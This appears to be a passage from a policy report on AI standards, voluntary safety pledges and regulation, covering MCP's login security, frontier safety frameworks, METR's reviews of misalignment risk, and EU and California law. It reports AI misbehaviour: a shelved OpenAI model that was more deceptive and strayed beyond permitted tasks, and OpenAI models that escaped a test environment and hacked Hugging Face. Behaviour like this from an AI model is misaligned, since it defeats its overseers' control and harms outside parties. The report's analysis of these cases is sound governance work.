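2. The assistant reads the document and sends the user to that login service, naming the calendar server as the place where it wants access.
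3. The user logs in and approves limited access, perhaps to read events but not create them.
4. The login service gives the assistant a short-lived code, which the assistant exchanges for a token.
5. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the server checks that the login service issued it for this server.

A thief might intercept the code in step 4, so the assistant proves that it was the program that asked for the code. Before step 2 it invents a long random number, the verifier, and sends only a scrambled version, the challenge:

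challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and BASE64URL writes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. The assistant sends the verifier when it exchanges the code for a token. The login service repeats the calculation and issues the token only if the result matches the challenge, so a thief who has seen the code and the challenge can't get a token without the verifier.

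The check in step 5 stops a different attack. Suppose the assistant also uses a malicious recipe server. If servers accepted any of the user's tokens, the recipe server could use the token it received to read the calendar. With the check, the calendar server rejects that token because it names the recipe server.

The March 2025 version lacked much of this protection. It also called for each MCP server to act as its own login service, which left difficult security work to people who might only want to share a calendar. Aaron Parecki, an OAuth specialist at the identity company Okta, argued publicly in April that MCP servers and login services should be separate. The June 2025 edition separated them and required applications to name the server they want a token for. Under the November 2025 edition, applications must stop if they can't confirm that a login service supports the challenge.

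These rules are optional, but strict for those who adopt them. A server can support MCP without any authorisation, and servers that run over the web "should" follow the procedure, which in specifications is weaker than "must". Servers that run on the user's own computer take their credentials from that computer instead. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse the use of a tool, but states that the protocol can't enforce this. That recommendation comes closest to OWASP's advice on excessive agency.

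Counts from 2025 suggest that many server operators took the easier option. Knostic, a security company, found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet that July and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. This is a serious failing for a server with access to private data but harmless for one that reports the weather, and a server that lists its tools freely may still require a login to use them. Astrix Security, which sells protection for credentials, examined about 5,200 open-source servers the same year. Roughly half relied on long-lived keys, and 8.5 percent used OAuth. These figures don't measure compliance, because servers that run on a user's computer can use such keys without breaking the rules. Neither study measured the frontier developers' own applications, and both are now more than a year old.

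### Whether developers follow or lead

AI developers have led on message formats. Anthropic released MCP, and its rivals adopted it within months, before any standards body had worked on it. Google did much the same with A2A. Raggett (2026) told W3C's agent group that the people drafting a charter for the IETF's agent group in January 2026 expected to start from existing protocols such as A2A. *Agent Communication Protocols*, the request for the IETF's July session, offers building blocks that open-source projects can adopt. The session's chairs said they could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them.

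The IETF session had debated how a task should continue when a user moves from one device to another. Four months later, *Building the Agent Host Protocol for sessions that continue across devices* (Peet and Lourens, 2026) presented an open protocol from Microsoft's GitHub for keeping agent sessions available across editors, phones and the cloud. GitHub didn't need a working group's approval to release it.

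On security, the influence runs partly the other way, from the open community to the developers. MCP's login procedure combines IETF specifications. The code challenge comes from an RFC published in 2015, the method for naming a server from one published in 2020, and the document that tells an application where to log in from one published in April 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft therefore follow security rules that an open community wrote, because their products need to log in to other companies' services, which already use OAuth. In the formula's terms, M was large before any of the four had written agent software.

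This is the best case so far for open groups, with two qualifications. First, the IETF designed most of these rules for ordinary applications, and they don't suit agents well. Kathleen Moriarty, a security specialist, remarked at the July session that people had found OAuth a poor fit for agents. Second, the developers' own project chose which rules to include and which to leave optional. In general, developers adopt mature security specifications that solve a problem they already have, and largely ignore new ones meant to define how agents should behave.

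| Rule | Main purpose | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's message format | Interoperability | Required, since a program that departs from it can't connect |
| MCP's login procedure | Security | Optional, with strict steps for those who use it |
| A person able to refuse an MCP tool's use | Safety | Recommended |
| Signatures on a bot's web requests | Identifying the bot | Voluntary, though a site may block unsigned bots |

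Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all implemented MCP's format, as shown by the outside servers that work with their products. It is much harder to establish how often those products ask users for approval before using a tool. A researcher could test this by setting up a server with a tool labelled "delete all files", asking each company's application to tidy a folder, and counting how often the user gets a chance to refuse.

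For payments, frontier developers have gone to the FIDO Alliance, a fee-charging membership body that developed the passkeys that replace passwords. In April 2026 it formed a group on how agents authenticate, whose chairs come from Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy company CVS Health, according to PPC Land (2026). Only organisations paying at least $30,250 a year may lead a group, though smaller members can contribute to the drafting. Google gave the alliance its Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy. A new version lets an agent pay when the user isn't present, for example to buy tickets the moment they go on sale, so the mandate may be the only evidence of what the user wanted.

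Mastercard and Visa chair a second FIDO group, on payments. The card companies already impose a security standard on merchants through contracts, and they could refuse an agent's payment that lacks a valid mandate. Neither W3C's agent group nor the IETF's has a member with that power over purchases. The FIDO Alliance gave no date for draft specifications when it announced the two groups.

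## Norms for severe risks and the record of voluntary pledges

The main norms for severe risks came from the developers themselves. They concern whether to release a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, the risk that a model might act against its operators, and how well a company guards a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Agent protocols can show whether a user allowed an assistant to buy concert tickets, but they don't address these subjects.

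### Who writes the norms

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help create biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Microsoft, Meta and xAI have since published their own. People in the field call these documents frontier safety frameworks, and they became the core of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

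Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on implementing the frameworks (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Unlike an IETF mailing list, the Forum is made up of the companies whose conduct the frameworks govern.

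Governments have mostly built on the developers' approach. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists nine processes for developers' safety policies, starting with "responsible capability scaling". The G7 countries back a voluntary framework through which companies report how they manage risk. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that its flexibility let many kinds of organisation take part in the first round but made their reports hard to compare.

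| Subject | Texts that developers use | Nearest text from an open group |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Their own frameworks, Forum reports, government guidance | The weapons category in MLCommons' AILuminate, which tests whether a model will help but not how much it could |
| Loss of control | Their own frameworks and risk reports | The "rogue agents" entry in OWASP's list for agents |
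| Security of model weights | Their own frameworks, RAND's security levels | None in OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications |

None of the open texts in the table specifies when a model is too dangerous to release or what a developer should do then. The proposed IETF group on agent communication put agents' "behavioral security" out of scope. Individual researchers have written fuller proposals for managing frontier risk, but those aren't the product of an open group. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) cites some of them.

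Developers will use an outsider's text, as they have in security. RAND, a research organisation, defined a scale of security levels for model weights that is specific enough for a company to measure itself against. Google DeepMind uses the scale in its framework, and Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

### Plenty of guidance

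Companies have plenty of general advice. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gathered 52 guidance documents from governments, standards bodies, industry groups and academics. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) merged the practices in them into a single framework. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) reports that this reduced 7,741 recommendations to 258, or about 30 to one. Such a large reduction suggests a lot of repetition, though merging must also have removed some useful detail.

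Crichton and colleagues identify five obstacles to following all this advice. There is too much of it, the sources overlap and sometimes conflict, the language is hard to understand, the documents set goals without explaining how to meet them, and one set of advice has to serve very different users. CSET wrote for organisations that adopt AI, and these problems are less serious for a frontier developer with its own safety researchers.

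The count is also weaker evidence on severe risks than on AI governance generally. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"* lists the framework's 34 topics, and none is named for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The closest are "Test & Evaluation" and "Model Safeguards", which may well include some relevant advice. Ten topics cover security, including access control and physical security. On this evidence, a developer could find ample advice on securing its systems and facilities but much less on deciding whether a model is too dangerous to run.

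Having many documents to choose from can weaken each of them. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who described feeling overwhelmed by the options. Roberts and Ziosi warn of "forum shopping", in which a company picks the body whose rules suit it best. Another general list would make that easier.

### The White House commitments

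In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI never signed. The signatories promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and publish reports on what their models can do.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

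OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 percent. Anthropic scored 80.0 percent, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 each. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent, and the average was 53.3 percent. The items that nearly every company met were much easier than the ones that few met.

| Promise | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
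| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Work with industry peers and standards bodies on identifying AI-made audio and images | At least 14 |
| Test for all the listed risks | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 (Anthropic) |
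| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies met the promise about joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Many met the promise about standards bodies by default, since eight of the 16 made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 83.9 percent on the commitment to label AI-made content, and six of them sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group with a specification for documenting where pictures and recordings came from. This is the study's best evidence that a shared specification helped companies keep a promise, but the companies helped run the group that wrote it, and the norm concerns deception more than catastrophe.

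Protecting model weights matters far more for preventing severe harm, and the companies did worst at it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators and the remaining two companies scored lower, so the 16 companies together earned at most 8 of 48 points, or about 17 percent. Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy instead of poor security, because describing defences in detail helps attackers.

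The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent for the other companies. Companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum, but that point explains at most 3.3 percentage points of the nearly 34-point gap. A more likely explanation is that the members are rich companies that build the most capable models and already had safety teams. The study does not show that joining the Forum changed what they did.

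The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues had no record of what each company would have done without them. They recommended that future pledges require companies to report this. They counted what companies published about themselves, so even a perfect score would reach only the "implemented" grade of uptake. The July 2023 commitments were also narrow. They covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, so a company whose next model matched its rivals' best had made no promises about that model.

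### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a later assessment that relies less on companies' own accounts. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gave seven independent experts evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including benchmark results, press investigations and companies' answers to a survey. The experts graded six areas of safety practice from A+ (4.3) to F (0).

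| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Preparing for extreme future risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |

Microsoft was not among the nine. Only the five companies in the table had published a safety framework, and the reviewers found faults in all five. They wanted more numerical thresholds, so that outsiders could tell what evidence would trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. xAI had not specified who decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and one reviewer thought this made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". None of the companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after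 staff had used it widely.

Companies can earn credit on the index for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though a company could reject that call and still test its models carefully. Reviewers chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute could not check most of what companies told it, so the grades are informed opinions about disclosed practice. The specific findings are more useful than the scores, especially the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause.

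### Anthropic's pause commitment

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

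Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished it had more powerful models. The second was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models by itself. Anthropic had put its third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, but had never fully defined the levels above it.

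Competition also played a part. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

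Anthropic changed the rule before it had reached the higher levels, so it did not ignore a threshold it had already crossed. The effect is much the same for anyone relying on the pledge, because the company removed the restraint as it neared the point where complying would have become burdensome. It deserves some credit for explaining the change openly, which was more honest than quietly leaving an unworkable promise on its website, though that would have looked better.

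An example with invented figures shows why pledges like this are hard to keep. Suppose Northmoor and one rival each have a model ready to sell. If Northmoor holds its model back for six months while the rival sells, it loses $2 billion. If both hold back, customers wait, and each company loses $300 million. A promise to pause only if the rival does too is therefore easier to keep than an unconditional one, but it lets each company wait for the other to go first. Once the rival has stopped, Northmoor could also gain by going ahead in secret, so the promise is worth little unless each company can check on the other.

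By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing on such conditions. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company would act first, and that the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's new policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, and the company began trying this before it had to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published three assessments in the autumn of 2026, under different terms.

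| Date | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| 5 November | Automated research section of the same report | A private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
| 5 November | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

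A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misalignment in its models is low. According to the report, the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. If a model were severely misaligned in some situations, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but Anthropic rates them only "somewhat likely" to succeed if the misalignment were present in all situations.

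Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed for METR that the risk was probably low. They judged this mainly from the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

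Their reason matters because it will expire. As a rough approximation,

chance of catastrophe = chance of severe misalignment × chance that the model could cause a catastrophe × chance that safeguards fail

where each chance assumes that the ones before it have come true. With invented values of 5, 1 and 40 percent, the result is 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000. If a more capable model raises the middle figure to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the result is 1 in 100. A favourable review that rests on the middle figure therefore says little about the next model.

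METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was similarly mixed. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. The changes did not necessarily loosen the thresholds, but Anthropic sets them, changes them and makes the first judgment on whether a model has crossed them.

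These reviews come closer to the "verified" grade than anything else on severe risks, though they don't reach it. METR assessed Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, and for the October review it relied entirely on what the company had written. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers still can't examine most of the evidence behind its main conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern here because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be risky to publish.

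### A model OpenAI held back

Developers do sometimes follow their own safety standards even when that means holding back a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do.

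This is stronger evidence of restraint than any pledge, because OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals kept selling theirs. It also weakens the argument that no company can hold back alone, at least for a single model. Delaying one release is still a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development indefinitely, and it doesn't stop staff from using the model inside the company.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own standards, which no open group had written. Outsiders can't rerun the tests or find out how close the decision was. The decision also wasn't purely voluntary, since California could by then penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The episode shows that internal norms can bind a company when its leaders want them to, but not what would happen if they didn't.

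### Whether open standards should wait

Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional standards bodies such as ISO should handle "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations such as MLCommons and government AI safety institutes. ISO's ties to governments and its certification schemes can create the pressure to comply that rules of restraint need, but it works by consensus, takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, and struggles with questions on which experts still disagree. In their proposal, ISO would write the general rules and its partners would supply the detailed tests.

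The record on severe risks supports the argument that formal standards move too slowly. According to Anthropic's published version history, six versions of its policy would have taken effect during an 18-month ISO project that began in December 2024. The subject is also unsettled. If a company with full access to its own models can't tell whether they have crossed a threshold, a committee is unlikely to agree on where to set it.

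Faster organisations have a weaker record. MLCommons finished a safety benchmark quickly, but frontier developers seldom report their results on it. Its jailbreak test and the IETF's work on AI training both missed their deadlines, so informal groups aren't reliably fast. Developers can change their own frameworks fastest, and four companies used that speed to loosen their promises. Roberts and Ziosi also studied fairness in language models, where people disagree about the goal itself. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help make a nerve agent, so the disputes over severe risks are mostly about measurement.

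Open groups have good reason to start early, because the first text tends to set the terms that others use later. Anthropic and GovAI both report that developers' frameworks informed the laws on frontier AI in California, New York and the EU. If an open group had published a rival text in 2023, lawmakers would have had a second model to copy, perhaps one with the independent audits and clear decision-makers that reviewers still find missing. An early text can also become useful later, when companies need it. No one used the IETF group's definition of AI training until four developers wanted a common signal, and they then adopted it within weeks.

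There are three reasons against starting early. First, open groups depend on whoever has time to attend. An interviewee in the Oxford study said that big technology companies pay people to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Second, volunteers lack access to unreleased models, and a public mailing list is a bad place to discuss which steps in pathogen production a model should refuse to explain. Third, early mistakes can be hard to undo. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol corrected a poor login design within three months, but the fix would have taken far longer if the design had been part of a formal standard.

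These objections apply mainly to thresholds, but much of a safety framework is ordinary risk management. Ziosi and colleagues compared five developers' frameworks with ISO's risk standards and found that each had elements the other lacked. The frameworks contained specific triggers, outside testing and, in some cases, channels for reporting serious incidents. However, they often failed to define risk, justify their thresholds or connect a test result to the likelihood and severity of harm. A test might show that a model raises a novice's chance of completing one dangerous laboratory step from 5 to 15 percent. A company can compare that result with its threshold, but to estimate the risk it also has to ask how many people would try, how many other steps they would face and how many people they could hurt. Risk managers in medicine and aviation have worked on such questions for decades, so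 developers can draw on settled knowledge for this part of their frameworks.

An open group could start by writing a short specification for how outsiders review a developer's risk report. It could state what a reviewer must be able to see, whether the company may veto publication, and how the published text must mark redactions. METR's October and November reviews followed different rules on these points. The group could agree on them without deciding which capabilities are dangerous, and developers and reviewers would not have to negotiate them each time. The specification would also be closer to a format than to a restraint, and informal groups have had the most success in getting companies to use formats.

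## Binding rules and how they use informal specifications

A shared specification for outside reviews would save developers and reviewers some negotiation, but it couldn't make a reluctant company admit a reviewer. A law can do that, or at least penalize refusal. Legislators seldom want to specify how a crawler should read a file or how a laboratory should test a model, so they leave such details to documents written by others. A volunteer group with no authority of its own can gain legal influence this way.

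### Four regimes in December 2026

Two regimes with penalties already apply to frontier developers, in the EU and California, and a third, New York's, begins on 1 January 2027. The fourth, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, consists of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

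| Regime | Main duties | Who checks | Sanction | Use of outside specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | Document the model, respect copyright opt-outs, summarise the training data; for the most capable models, also test for severe risks, reduce them and report incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; in serious cases, withdrawal of the model | The Code names RFC 9309, the robots.txt specification; harmonised standards may follow |
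| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish risk summaries, report critical incidents within 15 days | A state emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation | Developers must describe how they approach standards and best practices; the law names none |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same clause, but developers must give details |
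| White House Accord (voluntary) | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | The auditors that the companies hire | None announced | Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the companies that agreed to the Accord's deadlines. Microsoft is not among them. The promise of an auditor goes further than the White House commitments of 2023, which researchers could score only from what companies chose to publish. But each company will pay its own auditor, and nobody has said what happens if an audit goes badly. The White House announced the deadline for the control standards on 3 December, less than nine weeks before it falls. Nobody can write a good standard from scratch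 in that time, so the drafters will probably borrow from existing texts.

In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models began a year before the Commission could enforce them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice" and expects them to continue or intensify. If a dialogue fails, the AI Office can demand documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats that power as the foundation for the others, since the office can't judge a model it knows nothing about. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the office can then run its own evaluation of the model, require the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn or recalled.

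By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined anyone under these rules. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The Commission has moved faster under an older law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

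### California's first test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California officials decided the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) show how that could happen. A developer must report an incident of one of four kinds:

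- someone steals or alters a model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which takes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

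If a model breaks out and attacks another company without hurting anyone, only the last item could apply. The Act also defines "critical safety incident" inconsistently. Stealing a model's weights and causing only property damage counts as one in the part that protects whistleblowers but not in the part that requires reports.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier carried a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Pho that settling for the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but, after the hack, asked the state to strengthen it, Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (The Next Web, 2026).

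Outsiders have also used the law to try to hold OpenAI to its own promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group argued that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. OpenAI might now have to pay up to $1 million if the attorney general agrees and sues, whereas before 2026 a missing assessment would only have been an embarrassment.

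California Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, though the case shows little about SB 53. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in mid-November. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The two main accusations are deceptive safety claims and public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). California could have brought both kinds of claims before SB 53 existed.

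### A code that names a specification

An official document can give an informal text legal weight by citing it. The copyright chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) does this with robots.txt, committing signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as defined in RFC 9309. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing is optional, but signatories can use the Code as evidence that they meet the AI Act, while other developers must show this another way.

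With Northmoor, the invented developer, the route from draft text to fine looks like this:

1. The IETF publishes the robots.txt convention as RFC 9309 in 2022, with no penalty for ignoring it.
2. An EU copyright directive of 2019 lets companies copy works they can lawfully reach in order to analyse them by computer. The AI Act treats the collection of training data as a use of this permission. Copyright owners can withdraw the permission by reserving their rights, and online they should do so in a form that machines can read.
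3. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers to have a policy for finding and obeying these reservations.
4. The Code names RFC 9309 in 2025, and Northmoor signs.
5. Northmoor later sets its training crawler to ignore the file on thousands of news sites. Publishers see the visits in their logs and write to the complaints contact that the Code obliges Northmoor to provide. Nothing changes.
6. The AI Office raises the matter in a dialogue, then demands Northmoor's crawling records, then tells it to change the crawler. If Northmoor refuses or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it.

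Suppose Northmoor's worldwide turnover is €20 billion. The maximum fine is then €600 million. (The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.) In the earlier example, leaving out the pages of owners who object cost Northmoor $25 million a year more than it gained. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, obeying becomes cheaper once Northmoor puts the yearly chance of a maximum fine above about 4 percent (25 divided by 600).

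A real fine would probably be well below the maximum, so the chance of a fine would have to be higher. According to the AI Act's preamble, the AI Office will not check compliance work by work, so it is unlikely to act over one ignored newspaper but might act over a crawler setting that affects thousands.

The promise in the Code covers only crawling to collect training data, whether by the signatory's own crawlers or by others working on its behalf. It does not cover ChatGPT-User's fetches, and it most likely does not cover training on a collection that somebody else made independently, such as Common Crawl's.

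Signatories to the Code also accept later versions of robots.txt if the IETF shows that AI developers and copyright owners can both use them. They accept other machine-readable signals that a standards organisation has adopted, or that copyright owners widely use and the parties have generally agreed on in talks at EU level. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which signals should qualify. Kevin Kelley's training token would not clearly pass either test yet, since it is one person's draft and few sites have had time to use it. But the duty in the Act does not depend on the Code's list. Once Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that their software will read the token, they will find it hard to tell a regulator that they could not identify the reservation.

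Companies that stay outside the Code are its main weakness. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three chapters in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no promise about robots.txt. The Act still binds both companies, but without a named specification the AI Office has to argue first what the duty requires and then whether the company met it.

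### A harmonised standard that absorbs one

A European harmonised standard carries more legal weight than the Code. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write one. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the matching part of the Act, and a regulator who disagrees has to overcome that presumption.

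Informal groups, such as OWASP's AI Exchange, can supply material for a European standard. The committee writing the standard may rewrite or drop that material, and the volunteers lose control of the text once the committee adopts it. If they later improve the version on their own website, the standard stays the same until the committee reopens it. The payment-card companies' old rule avoided this delay by always pointing to OWASP's current edition.

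Harmonised standards can therefore make an informal text much stronger, but they are late. The Commission's original request, which covered high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants, set a deadline of April 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on those uses, largely because the standards weren't ready. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models was in place by December 2026. The Code was meant to fill the gap until one arrived, and it will probably keep doing so for some time.

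OWASP's lists are also free online, while formal standards often cost money. An ISO standard for managing AI, for example, sells for 199 Swiss francs. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest in free access to harmonised standards can override the publishers' copyright, because these standards form part of EU law. A small civil-society group may therefore find the European standard easier to get than the international one it draws on.

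### A statute that makes companies describe their practice

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" several subjects, the first of which is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It names no particular specification. The Governor of California (2025) summarized this requirement in stronger terms, as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" these standards and practices. Under the statute's wording, a developer could probably comply by writing that it reviews outside standards each year and uses those it finds helpful.

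The wording of a company's framework determines whether an informal specification becomes binding, because SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Suppose Northmoor writes, "We run MLCommons' AILuminate weapons tests before each release and withhold any model graded below Good." If it then releases a model graded Fair, it has broken its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. Nobody in California's government had to choose AILuminate or even know about it. A rival that wrote only "we consult relevant benchmarks" could release the same model without breaking its framework.

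This rewards vague drafting, because the more precisely a company commits to an outside specification, the easier it is to show that the company broke its commitment. A developer can also loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company carries out its framework, so a company that names a specification and ignores it is also at risk. On the uptake scale, SB 53 pushes companies towards "named" and punishes false claims of "implemented", but it doesn't require any company to move up.

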